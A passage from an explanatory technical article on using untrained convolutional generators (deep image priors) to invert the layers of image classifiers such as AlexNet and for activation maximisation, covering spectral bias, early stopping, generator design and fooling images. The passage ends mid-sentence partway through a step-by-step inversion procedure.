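# Deep image priors for inverting neural networks and for activation maximisation

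## Two questions put to a trained classifier, and why they need an image prior

A deep image prior keeps a computed image close to the look of a natural photograph. The method represents the image as the output of an untrained convolutional neural network and adjusts that network's weights instead of adjusting the pixels directly. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2020) applies it mostly to restoring photographs by removing noise, filling in missing regions and raising the resolution. The paper also uses it to study neural networks already trained to recognise objects, which is the subject here.

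Inversion searches for an image that reproduces the activity a photograph causes inside a trained network. Activation maximisation searches for the image that makes one chosen neuron respond as strongly as possible. Both produce a picture, which is useful because these networks have millions of weights and nobody can make sense of them by reading them. Both searches need an *image prior*, which is anything that makes them settle on some images over others that fit equally well. Without one, they tend to return something close to television static.

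### What the classifier computes

The network under study is the *classifier*, written Φ. It is already trained, and its weights stay fixed throughout. Its input is a grid of pixels. For AlexNet, the oldest classifier in the main experiments, the grid is 227 by 227 with three colour values per pixel, or 154,587 numbers.

These numbers pass through a series of layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of small blocks of weights called filters. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. That sum is the activation of one neuron. The sums from all positions form a new grid, or channel, with high values wherever the image matches the filter. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets negative activations to zero, and after some layers a max-pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each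 small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. The next convolutional layer takes the resulting channels as its input. In the last few layers, which are fully connected, every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, and three fully connected ones, fc6 to fc8. Its training data were about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, give these sizes for a close copy of it:

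| Layer | Channels (conv) or neurons (fc) | Width of the image patch that affects one neuron, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 51 |
| conv3 | 384 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 163 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc8 | 1,000 | whole image |

VGG-16 and VGG-19 are similar in design to AlexNet but deeper, with filters only 3 pixels wide. Their convolutional layers are grouped into five blocks and numbered by block and position, so conv3_2 is the second convolution of the third block. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers and VGG-19 has 16. Both end in fc6, fc7 and fc8, as AlexNet does.

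The activations of one layer for a given image are the image's *representation* at that layer. Φ(x) stands for this list of numbers, for whichever layer is under study. The neurons of fc8 are the output neurons, one per class, and the value of an output neuron is its *logit*. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ into probabilities:

$$s_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

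Softmax turns logits of 5, 3 and 1 into probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 105, 103 and 101 give exactly the same probabilities. So a "confidence" near 100% means that one logit is well above the others, but it doesn't show how large that logit is.

### Two searches by gradient

For inversion, take a photograph x₀, compute its representation Φ(x₀), put the photograph away, and solve

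$$\min_x \; \|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2$$

The expression is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of activations. Any image that makes it zero is a *pre-image* of the representation. The original photograph is one pre-image, and there are usually many others.

For activation maximisation, pick the neuron with index m and solve

$$\max_x \; \Phi(x)_m$$

The same tool handles both. Training a network relies on backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each weight would change the error. The calculation can run one step further back, to the input, and it then gives the effect of a small change in each pixel. With the weights frozen, activation maximisation repeats the step

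$$x \leftarrow x + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial \Phi(x)_m}{\partial x}$$

where ε is a small step size. Inversion steps downhill on the mismatch instead. Mahendran and Vedaldi start from random noise, so that any structure in the finished image must come from the representation or from the prior.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). The method searches for the input of fixed norm (overall size) that most activates a hidden neuron, rescaling the input after every gradient step. They tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12×12-pixel patches of natural images.

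### Why the unaided search fails

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the representation is their sum, Φ(x) = x₁ + x₂. If the value to invert is 10, then (5, 5), (9, 1) and (−90, 100) are all pre-images. The mismatch is zero for each, so we cannot distinguish them using Φ alone.

The image the search finds depends on where it starts. The mismatch is (x₁ + x₂ − 10)², and its derivative with respect to either pixel is 2(x₁ + x₂ − 10). Every step therefore changes both pixels by the same amount and preserves the difference between them, so noise in the starting image remains in the result. A search that starts at (0, 0) ends at (5, 5), and one that starts at (−95, 95) ends at (−90, 100).

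Something similar happens in AlexNet on a larger scale. The fc8 layer has 1,000 activations against 154,587 pixel values. Around any given image there are at least 153,587 independent directions in which the pixels can shift slightly without any first-order effect on the logits, and a gradient step from that image makes no correction along any of them. (Counting gives no such argument for conv1. Its filters sit 4 pixels apart, which makes 55 × 55 positions in 96 channels, or 290,400 activations, more numbers than the image contains. Mahendran and Vedaldi did find the first few layers to be almost exactly invertible.)

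Inversion is meant to expose some of this ambiguity. A good classifier should give much the same output for a fox and for the same fox in different light, so both images should be pre-images, and comparing them shows which differences the classifier discards. But the static is a pre-image too, so we can't tell whether an image is useful from how well it matches. When Mahendran and Vedaldi considerably weakened the prior in their inversions of AlexNet, the match stayed very accurate, but the images barely resembled natural ones. Across 100 photographs, the average error for fc8 was 5.3% with the weakest smoothness penalty they tabulated and 8.5% with a penalty a hundred times heavier, yet they preferred the heavier one because its images were easier to interpret.

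Activation maximisation has the extra problem that a maximum may not exist. In the two-pixel classifier, x₁ + x₂ has no maximum, because brighter pixels always raise it. Even when the pixel values are kept in range, the result can be useless. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) shows a typical case from a variant of AlexNet. A search that starts from a random image and follows the gradient of the "bell pepper" output neuron arrives at fine-grained noise, which the classifier labels as a bell pepper.

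The same three researchers had tested this earlier in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and followed the gradient of one class's softmax probability until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The images were mostly unrecognisable. Adding a penalty made them more recognisable but slightly lowered the confidence, the same trade-off as in inversion.

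They also produced such "fooling images" without gradients, using an evolutionary algorithm that mutates images at random and keeps whichever scores highest for each class. When each pixel could mutate independently, 20,000 generations produced images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The median confidence over all classes was only 21.59%, so although some static is classified as a lion, this method did not find an equivalent for most classes. With an encoding that favours regular patterns such as symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for natural images. These images are not noisy. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, but a person who did not know the label would not call it a baseball. This is a problem for any prior that only removes noise, because an image can be clean and still look nothing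 like its class.

Their leading hypothesis is that this happens because AlexNet estimates only p(class | image), the probability of a class given an image. To do this, it divides the space of all possible images into regions, and real photographs fill only a small part of each region. A search for high confidence moves away from the borders and may end up deep inside the target class's region but far from every photograph. A model that also estimated p(image), the probability of encountering such an image, could discount the label on very improbable images.

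They also tried retraining the classifier with fooling images as a 1,001st class, which lowered the median confidence for new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same treatment did not help a small classifier of handwritten digits, even when repeated 15 times. All these figures come from early classifiers and are weak evidence of how easily a modern one is fooled, but they apply directly here because several of the deep-image-prior experiments use AlexNet.

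### Penalties as a stand-in for natural images

An image prior supplies from outside the judgement about p(image) that the classifier lacks. Ideally it would restrict the search to *natural pre-images*, meaning pre-images that also look like natural images. But nobody has a formula for the set of natural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi substitute two penalties, and minimise

$$\frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2}{\|\Phi(x_0)\|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \sum_i |x_i|^\alpha + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j} \left( (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 \right)^{\beta/2}$$

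The fraction is the inversion mismatch, divided by the size of the target to make it comparable across layers. The middle term, the norm term, is computed over all pixel values after subtracting the mean, and keeps them in a sensible range. Its exponent α is 6, so a value twice as far from the mean adds 64 times as much to the term. The last term is *total variation* (TV), a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The two λs weight the two penalties.

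The two-pixel image has only one pair of neighbours, so with β = 2 the TV term is (x₁ − x₂)². This equals 0 for (5, 5), 64 for (9, 1) and 36,100 for (−90, 100), so the search now ends at (5, 5) wherever it starts. Because the penalty selects the smoothest candidate, the search would end there even if the original photograph had been (9, 1).

Strictly, total variation uses the exponent β = 1. Along a single row of pixels, the penalty for going from 0 to 10 is then 10, whether the change happens in one step or in ten steps of 1. This preserves sharp edges but also isolated spikes, which Mahendran and Vedaldi saw scattered over their reconstructions. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump and 10 in total for the ten small steps. The spikes disappear, but the image looks washed out. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted the blur, and researchers still call the β = 2 penalty TV.

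They set λ_V partly by eye, at 0.5 for the early layers of AlexNet, 5 for the middle ones and 50 from conv5 onwards. That is reasonable if the aim is a legible picture, but some of the apparent difference between layers comes from these settings.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, extended the objective to activation maximisation. They replaced the mismatch with −Φ(x)_m, divided by a scaling constant, and kept the penalties. They also capped the brightness of each pixel and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels before each step. The shifts give crisper results because they even out the coarse sampling in the classifier's early layers.

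The penalty also affects the result of activation maximisation. A two-pixel neuron that detects edges, Φ(x) = x₁ − x₂, determines which pixel is brighter in the result, but the size of the difference depends on the penalty. Maximising (x₁ − x₂) − λ(x₁ − x₂)² gives a difference of 1/(2λ), which is 5 for λ = 0.1 and 50 for λ = 0.01.

To test whether the penalties help human viewers, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed 13 people new to this research pairs of inversions of the same photograph, made with different penalty strengths, and asked which was easier to understand. For all four AlexNet layers tested, using some penalty worked better than using none, and for very deep layers the strong penalty worked best. The study was small, and it measured how easy the pictures were to read, not how faithful they were to the classifier.

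They argue for leaving out unnatural images because people apply these classifiers to natural images, so behaviour elsewhere is of comparatively little interest. That reasoning works for someone who wants to know what a classifier does with photographs, but not for security, where an attacker can choose the input and an image prior would hide the unnatural images that fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a camera that accepts a pattern of noise as somebody's face.

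TV is a *handcrafted* prior, meaning that someone wrote down a rule for what images should look like. A *learned* prior comes from training a network on many images. Ulyanov and colleagues regard TV as weak but relatively unbiased, and learned priors as better-looking but liable to carry over biases from their training set. This hardly matters in photo repair, where any plausible detail is welcome, but it matters a great deal in studying a classifier, because detail added by the prior looks like evidence about the classifier. The deep image prior counts as handcrafted because its generator has had no training, yet Ulyanov and colleagues claim that its inversions are at least as interpretable as those of a network trained to do the inversion.

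## How an untrained network acts as an image prior

The searches in the previous section adjust the pixels of the image x directly. The deep image prior keeps the same losses but writes the image as

$$x = f_\theta(z)$$

Here f is a convolutional network, the *generator*, θ stands for its weights, and z is a fixed block of random numbers, the *code tensor*. The search now adjusts θ. For a loss E(x), the problem becomes

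$$\min_\theta \; E(f_\theta(z))$$

with no TV term or other penalty. The weights start out random, and every new image needs its own search from a new random start.

### From random numbers to a picture

Ulyanov and colleagues use variations on one generator in most of their experiments. By default, the code tensor z has the same height and width as the image and 32 channels of random values between 0 and 0.1. They often add a little fresh noise to z at every step, which slows the fitting but doesn't prevent a perfect fit in the end.

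The generator is an *hourglass network*, meaning that it shrinks its input in steps and then enlarges it again. The shrinking half has five levels, each with a convolutional layer that moves its filters two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which halves the height and width. A 512×512 grid ends up as 16×16, and each position then corresponds to a 32×32 block of the finished picture. The other half doubles the height and width five times by *upsampling*. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each value into a 2×2 block, while bilinear upsampling blends neighbouring values. More convolutional layers follow each doubling. The non-linearity is LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of setting them to zero.

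Many versions also have *skip connections*, which carry a grid from the shrinking half to the level of the same size in the enlarging half, bypassing the deeper levels. In the default generator, each skip connection has 4 channels, compared with 128 on the main path, so it carries only a little fine-grained structure.

Each step of the search starts with a forward pass. The generator turns z into an image, and the loss function turns the image into a single number. For inversion, this includes running the image through the classifier Φ and comparing the two representations. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss and arrives at the gradient for the pixels, ∂E/∂x. A direct search would change the pixels at this point. With the deep image prior, the calculation carries on through the generator to its weights:

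$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} = J^\top \frac{\partial E}{\partial x}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

J is the Jacobian, a table with a row for every pixel value and a column for every weight. Each entry is the effect of a small change in one weight on one pixel value. The search repeatedly changes θ a little and computes the new image. The whole search takes several minutes per image.

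### A penalty of zero or infinity

Total variation adds a term R(x) to the loss. The deep image prior adds no such term, but Ulyanov and colleagues suggest treating it as if it did. R(x) would then be zero for every image the generator can produce with weights not too far from their random starting values, and infinite for every other image.

The condition that the weights stay near their starting values is essential. In the first version of their paper, from 2018, Ulyanov and colleagues defined R(x) as zero for every image that the generator can produce from z. But the default generator has about two million weights, and a 512×512 colour image has only 786,432 values. They acknowledge in the same paper that the generator can fit almost any image, including random noise, so this penalty would be zero for nearly every image and would rule out almost nothing. The 2020 version adds the condition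 but doesn't specify how far is too far. In practice, the number of steps determines how far the weights move.

Even with the condition, this interpretation is a simplification, because a penalty of zero or infinity ranks all reachable images equally, while the actual search reaches some of them much sooner than others.

The starting point of the search is also part of the prior. Ulyanov and colleagues show pictures that several generators produce with random weights, before any fitting. Although z is noise, the pictures contain soft blobs and textures that repeat across the frame, and each picture has its own palette. A generator with one downsampling step produces small structures, and one with five produces large ones. Skip connections produce a mixture of sizes, closer to that in photographs.

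### Slow to fit noise

To find out how the generator treats different images, Ulyanov and colleagues trained it to reproduce a target image x₀ by minimising ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖². They used four targets: a natural photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels in random order, and white noise. The loss fell much faster for the two recognisable photographs than for the scrambled one and the white noise. The scrambled photograph has the same pixel values as the original in a different arrangement, so the difference in speed between those two must depend on how pixels relate to their neighbours.

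When fitted to a noisy photograph, the network reproduces the picture before the noise. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted a network to a JPEG file with visible compression damage and show its output after 100, 600, 2,400 and 50,000 steps. By 2,400 steps, the output has most of the picture without the halos and blocky patches caused by compression. By 50,000 steps, it has those too. The loss improves throughout, so it can't be used to tell when the picture starts getting worse.

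### Why the order of fitting matters

A short calculation shows how a generator that can fit anything can still favour some images. If the weights change by a small amount Δθ, the image changes by roughly JΔθ. A gradient step on the weights is Δθ = −ηJᵀ∇E, where η is the step size and ∇E is the gradient for the pixels. Putting the two together gives

$$\Delta x \approx -\eta \, J J^\top \nabla E$$

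Searching directly over the pixels would give Δx = −η∇E. To this approximation, the generator only multiplies the pixel gradient by the matrix JJᵀ. This matrix has a row and a column for every pixel value, and an entry is large when the same weights strongly change two pixels in the same direction. In a convolutional generator, nearly every weight affects many pixels, so changing one pixel tends to change others.

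Take an image of two pixels and a generator with two weights:

$$x_1 = 0.55\,\theta_1 + 0.45\,\theta_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.45\,\theta_1 + 0.55\,\theta_2$$

This generator can produce any two-pixel image. Its matrix is

$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495 \\ 0.495 & 0.505 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the smooth pattern (1, 1) by this matrix gives (1, 1) again, so its gain is 1. Multiplying the alternating pattern (1, −1) gives (0.01, −0.01), a gain of 0.01. (In the language of linear algebra, the gains are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ.)

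With the loss E = ½‖x − x₀‖², the pixel gradient is simply the remaining error, x − x₀. Each step therefore multiplies the error along a pattern with gain λ by 1 − ηλ. For η = 0.5 this factor is 0.5 for the smooth pattern and 0.995 for the alternating one. Suppose the clean photograph is (5, 5) and noise has turned it into (7, 3). Starting from (0, 0), the search goes as follows:

| Steps | Smooth error left | Alternating error left | Image |
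|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | (0, 0) |
| 10 | 0.1% | 95% | (5.09, 4.90) |
| 100 | almost 0% | 61% | (5.79, 4.21) |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 0.7% | (6.99, 3.01) |

After 10 steps the image is close to the clean photograph, and after 1,000 it contains nearly all of the noise. A direct search with the same step size would reach (6.99, 3.00) after only 10 steps and would never pass near (5, 5). However, the generator cannot separate noise from genuine detail. If the clean photograph had been (7, 3), a sharp edge, stopping after 10 steps would have blurred the edge away.

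The gains also matter when the loss leaves part of the image undetermined. Suppose a classifier's representation is just the first pixel, Φ(x) = x₁, and the value to invert is 10. A direct search from (0, 0) ends at (10, 0). With the generator, each step moves the two pixels in the ratio 0.505 to 0.495, and the search ends at (10, 9.80). Both images match the representation perfectly, but the generator has filled in the missing pixel with nearly the same value as its neighbour. The search doesn't need to stop early here. Ulyanov and colleagues distinguish denoising from raising the resolution in the same way. In denoising, the clean image doesn't minimise the loss, so the search has to stop early, near the clean image. In raising the resolution, the true image fits perfectly, and the prior is needed only to select among the perfect fits. Inverting the representation of a clean photograph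 is like raising the resolution in this respect.

For a real generator the calculation is only approximate, because J changes as the weights change. *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on these methods, explains that under certain assumptions about the starting weights, the calculation becomes exact as the number of channels goes to infinity. JJᵀ, known as the neural tangent kernel, then stays constant. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent, while Ulyanov and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. This changes the matrix, so the numbers don't apply directly to their experiments.

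Alkhouri and colleagues checked the formula against a small real network with three layers and 256 channels, which they trained by gradient descent to remove noise from a one-dimensional square wave. The quality of the result rose and fell during training very nearly as the formula predicts. The largest gain was more than 4,000 times the smallest, compared with 100 times in the two-pixel example. In a network with 15 hidden layers, the ratio was above 10 billion.

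They also give a formula for the expected error at step t. For denoising, with a generator whose output starts at zero, it comes down to

$$\sum_i \left[ (1-\eta\lambda_i)^{2t} s_i^2 + \sigma^2 \left(1-(1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\right)^2 \right]$$

where sᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the clean image and σ is the strength of the noise. The part with sᵢ is what the search hasn't recovered yet, and it shrinks over time. The part with σ is the noise it has let in, and it grows. The best moment to stop depends on the sᵢ, so it differs between images even when everything else is the same. When Alkhouri and colleagues denoised four photographs of cats from identical starting weights, each had its best result at a different step.

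### Smooth patterns first

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi explain why the smooth patterns have high gains in a simple two-layer generator, and Alkhouri and colleagues set out their explanation. The patterns are close to sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves have the highest gains, and the gains shrink by a roughly constant factor from each pattern to the next. If that factor were 0.9, the 45th pattern would have about 1% of the gain of the first, the same ratio as in the two-pixel example. Natural images consist mostly of slow waves (low frequencies), so most of a photograph lies along the high-gain patterns. White noise contains all frequencies equally and lies mostly along the low-gain patterns.

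Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, tested whether real generators behave like this. They used a one-dimensional signal made of two sine waves, with 5 and 50 cycles. A ten-layer convolutional generator took 45 steps to fit the 5-cycle wave and 151 to fit the 50-cycle wave. This preference for low frequencies is called *spectral bias*. When they replaced the convolutional layers with fully connected ones, the network fitted both waves at the same rate, whatever its depth or width.

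They then compared the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB), that different networks reached on nine noisy images, reduced to a quarter of their size. An increase of 10 dB means the mean squared error is ten times smaller. They took each network's best value from the whole run, to avoid penalising any network for a badly chosen stopping point. The convolutional generator reached 27.47 dB, while two fully connected hourglass networks reached only 20.54 and 19.17 dB. But a fourth network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its brightness, reached 27.58 dB. It has a spectral bias but no convolutional layers, so the bias seems to matter more than convolution for denoising, at least on these small images.

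The explanation also implies that the method should fail on smooth noise, and Chakrabarty and Maji confirmed this. They added low-frequency noise to two finely detailed photographs, and the output was never clean. After 20 steps it contained the noise but not the detail, and after 500 steps it contained both.

Shi, Mettes and colleagues (2021), in *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, measured the bias and then altered it. They split images into five frequency bands and tracked how closely the output matched the target in each. In denoising, repairing JPEG damage and filling in missing regions, the best result came when the lowest band matched almost perfectly and the highest had hardly begun to match. They then capped how strongly each convolutional layer can amplify its input, which limits how well the generator can reproduce high frequencies. With the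 cap at 2, the output no longer got worse after reaching its best quality. At 3 the noise came back, and at 1 the generator also lost some of the picture's structure. The cap wasn't the only change, because they had to replace the usual normalisation layers to make it work. Still, this is stronger evidence than the order in which frequencies appear, because changing the bias also changed how the generator fitted noise.

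### Convolution and upsampling

At least two components of the hourglass network could favour smooth images. Convolutional filters spread each value over its neighbourhood, and upsampling turns a coarse grid into a fine one by copying or blending values.

Upsampling smooths by construction. Chakrabarty and Maji treat it as inserting zeros between the values and then applying a fixed smoothing filter. Relative to a uniform area, a wave of frequency k comes through nearest-neighbour upsampling by a factor L at a strength of

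$$\frac{\sin(\pi L k)}{\pi L k}$$

and through bilinear upsampling at the square of that. For a doubling (L = 2) and a wave that repeats every four pixels (k = 0.25), nearest-neighbour upsampling keeps 64% of the wave and bilinear keeps 41%. A uniform area keeps 100% in both cases. The hourglass network upsamples five times, although the convolutional layers in between can restore some of the loss.

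Heckel and Hand's *deep decoder* comes close to testing upsampling alone. As Alkhouri and colleagues describe it, the network has no shrinking half and no filters wider than one pixel. Its weights only mix the channels at each position, so only the fixed upsampling steps connect a pixel to its neighbours. The standard version has 100,224 weights, about one for every eight values in a 512×512 colour image. It can't reproduce arbitrary noise however long the search runs, but it still produces decent pictures.

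Shi and colleagues ran it on 68 photographs with three strengths of artificial noise, next to the original hourglass network and other methods. CBM3D is an older method without neural networks, which groups similar patches of the image and filters them together. The figures are PSNR in dB:

| Method | Weak noise (σ = 15) | Medium (σ = 25) | Strong (σ = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourglass network (Ulyanov and colleagues) | 30.58 | 27.84 | 24.59 |
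| Deep decoder (Heckel and Hand) | 28.66 | 26.60 | 24.06 |
| Hourglass network with random sampling (Cheng and colleagues) | 30.77 | 28.08 | 24.71 |
| Capped network (Shi and colleagues) | 30.80 | 28.15 | 24.83 |
| CBM3D | 33.52 | 30.71 | 27.38 |

The deep decoder comes within about 2 dB of the hourglass network at weak noise and within about 0.5 dB at strong noise. Fixed upsampling and a limited number of weights therefore account for much of the effect. The hourglass network's advantage is largest at weak noise, where more fine detail is left to recover. All four untrained generators score well below CBM3D on this test.

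Convolutional layers can produce a spectral bias without upsampling, however. Shi and colleagues removed the shrinking half of the hourglass network and then the upsampling, which left a plain stack of convolutional layers. This network still learned low frequencies before high ones, but it learned the high ones sooner than the version with upsampling did, and its best result was worse. Upsampling therefore strengthens the bias to a level that suits photographs better.

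Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, approach the question through mathematics. They proved that as the number of channels goes to infinity, the output of a convolutional network with random weights and a noise input becomes a *Gaussian process*. This is a random image in which the pixel values follow a joint normal distribution, so their correlations describe it completely. Here the correlation between two pixels depends only on their positions relative to each other. For a layer with an ordinary ReLU, if ρ is the correlation going in, the correlation coming out is

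$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + (\pi - \arccos\rho)\,\rho\right)$$

Different pixels in white noise are uncorrelated, so ρ = 0. One layer raises ρ to 0.32, and a second raises it to 0.49. But the formula gives the same values for neighbouring pixels as for pixels at opposite ends of the image, so the whole image gets a shared brightness without becoming locally smooth. In this limit, local smoothness has to come from somewhere else. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments with one-dimensional networks that upsampling creates longer-range correlations even when the input is white noise.

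The formula describes the picture before the search begins, in a network with infinitely many channels. It does not contradict Shi and colleagues' finding that a network without upsampling still favours low frequencies, because they measured what happens during the search, in a network with 128 channels.

Cheng and colleagues also use their result to treat denoising as statistical inference, with the random-weight network as the prior over images. They add random noise to every gradient step, which in theory samples images compatible with both the prior and the data, and then average the resulting images. The search settles at a distance from the noisy target that matches the noise level and doesn't go on to fit the noise. A penalty on large weights didn't have this effect. In the table above, their method beats ordinary gradient descent by 0.12 to 0.24 dB. For small networks with enough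 channels, solving the Gaussian process exactly gave results close to those of the deep image prior, so the limit captures much of the real generator's behaviour.

One result fits poorly with theories about infinitely wide networks. In the experiment with two sine waves, Chakrabarty and Maji also varied the number of channels. Widening the network narrowed the slow wave's lead, and with 1,280 channels per layer the network generally fitted the fast wave first. The slow wave might still have had the higher gain, because a pattern converges slowly when its gain is too high for the step size as well as when it is too low. With ηλ = 1.9, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so the error changes sign and shrinks by only 10%, while a pattern with half that gain has only 5% of its error left after one step. If the wider network had higher gains and the step size stayed the same, the slow wave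 could have fallen behind in this way, but this is a guess that the experiment didn't test. Their result for depth agrees better with the theory. Deeper networks separated the two waves more, which is consistent with Alkhouri and colleagues' finding that the ratio between the largest and smallest gains grows quickly with depth.

### Explanations that don't rely on frequency

Alkhouri and colleagues also present a rival theory, in which the generator favours images of low *rank*. An image has low rank if all of its rows are combinations of a few basic rows. The argument replaces the generator with a much simpler model, in which the image is a matrix UUᵀ and the search adjusts U. If U starts very small, the steps are tiny and the measurements meet certain conditions, the search ends at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a quantity that tends to be small when the rank is low.

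The two theories make different predictions for an image of fine vertical stripes. Every row is identical, so the image has rank 1 and should be easy to fit under the low-rank theory. Under the frequency theory, it should be slow to fit because the stripes are high-frequency. In Chakrabarty and Maji's standard network, the fast sine wave took more than three times as long to fit as the slow one, even though it was also perfectly regular. This favours the frequency theory, although a one-dimensional signal doesn't test rank directly. The low-rank argument also assumes a two-layer linear network, and Alkhouri and colleagues note that it partly breaks down with non-linear activations.

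Ulyanov and colleagues offer their own explanation, which they call speculation. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so the generator tends to produce pictures whose parts resemble each other. Natural images often have this property too, because bricks, leaves and fur repeat. The network's hourglass shape extends the resemblance to structures of several sizes.

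This may not explain denoising, since the coordinate-based network matched the convolutional generator without sharing filters across positions. A preference for low frequencies can't fully explain the results either. When Ulyanov and colleagues removed half the pixels of a photograph at random and filled them in again, the deep image prior scored 32.22 dB on "Barbara", a test image with a lot of fine detail, while a method based on a dictionary of small convolutional patterns scored 28.14 dB. When used to quadruple the resolution of 14 photographs, it averaged 27.00 dB, ahead of standard bicubic enlargement (26.05 dB) and total variation (26.42 dB), and its edges were visibly sharper. Blurring alone wouldn't produce these results. Shi and colleagues combine the two ideas by suggesting that, among the high frequencies, the generator fits detail that repeats across the image sooner and better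 than it fits random noise.

### Different generators give different priors

The deep image prior varies with the generator's architecture. Ulyanov and colleagues compared three networks on a benchmark of photographs with real camera noise. Their hourglass network scored 41.95 dB. A U-Net, which is similar but has much wider skip connections, scored 35.05 dB, and a ResNet without such connections scored 31.95 dB. The U-Net's mean squared error was therefore about five times the hourglass network's, and the ResNet's was ten times.

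They suspect that the U-Net's prior is too weak because its wide skip connections make it fit too fast, and that the ResNet's prior is too strong because it fits too slowly. If so, part of the difference comes from when the search stopped, and giving each network its own stopping point might reduce it. CBM3D scored only 30.13 dB on this benchmark, but it beat the deep image prior on nine images with artificial noise. It scored 31.42 dB there, while the deep image prior scored 29.22 dB in a single run and 31.00 dB after averaging over the last steps and over two runs.

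The best design for filling in large holes is different again. Deeper generators did better, and adding skip connections made the result much worse, even though the denoising network has them. This makes sense if depth determines how far one pixel influences another. The loss doesn't involve the pixels inside the hole, so the generator can only fill them in by linking them to pixels outside. Skip connections shorten the route from the code tensor to the image and favour small structures, which don't reach across a large gap. Ulyanov and colleagues also got better results here when they replaced the random code tensor with two smooth ramps, one horizontal and one vertical, so the code tensor is also part of the prior.

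The best design also depends on the image. According to the summary in *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising* (Meyer, Wissel and colleagues, 2026), *The Devil is in the Upsampling* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) recommends shallow, wide generators for images with fine texture and deep, narrow ones for images with coarse texture. Adding skip connections has much the same effect as making the generator shallower, except in very deep networks. The advice on depth agrees with the random-weight pictures, where depth determined the size of the structures, and with Chakrabarty and Maji's finding that deep, narrow networks separate frequencies most.

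Meyer and colleagues built on this for microscope images. They searched combinations of depth, width, skip connections and number of steps on 110 calibration images, then gave each new image the settings that had worked best for similar ones. This gave better results than Ulyanov and colleagues' original settings on several test sets, particularly for very noisy images, and ran three times as fast. Matching images by microscope and specimen type worked at least as well as comparing the pictures themselves.

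These results are all for restoration, where PSNR can measure the distance to a clean original. Inversion and activation maximisation use different variants of the hourglass network, with different settings, and a generator that is good at removing camera noise may not be the best one for studying a classifier.

### No knowledge of objects

The untrained generator contributes only information about how pixels relate to each other. Ulyanov and colleagues point out that it has no information about what any class of object looks like, so they don't expect it to fill in a missing face correctly, for example. It fills large holes by continuing the surrounding textures. Some networks trained to raise image resolution can generate convincing fine detail, which Ulyanov and colleagues say is impossible for a method with no information about other images.

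For studying a classifier, an untrained generator has an advantage over a learned prior. If an inverted image contains a recognisable muzzle, the generator can't have learned it from training images of dogs. It can still contribute smooth shading, repeated texture and a consistent palette.

But the lack of training also limits which images the prior can exclude. The generator favours smooth, self-similar pictures, so it has no obvious way to rule out the clean, repetitive fooling images from the previous section.

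## Inverting a layer of the classifier

Inversion with a deep image prior keeps the mismatch from ordinary inversion and puts the generator where the pixels used to be:

$$\min_\theta \; \|\Phi(f_\theta(z)) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2$$

Layers after the one under study play no part. The search runs as follows:

1. Run the photograph x₀ through the classifier as far as the chosen layer, store the activations Φ(x₀), and put the photograph away.
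2. Fill the code tensor z with random numbers and give the generator random weights θ.
3. Run the generator to get an image, x = f_θ(z).
4. Bring the image to the size and range of pixel values that the classifier expects.
5. Run it through the classifier to the same layer and add up the squared differences from Φ(x₀).
6. Backpropagate through the classifier and then the generator, and change θ slightly. The classifier's weights and z stay as they are.
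7. Return to step 3 until the planned number of steps is over, and keep the last image.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. AlexNet's training subtracted the average ImageNet image from every photograph, so the search has to subtract it from the generated image too, or the activations will be wrong. The image also has to be 227×227, but a generator that halves its grid six times works most easily with a side length divisible by 64. It can produce a 256×256 image, which is then cropped or resized to 227×227. Gradients pass through either operation.

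The gradient in step 6 has a part from each network:

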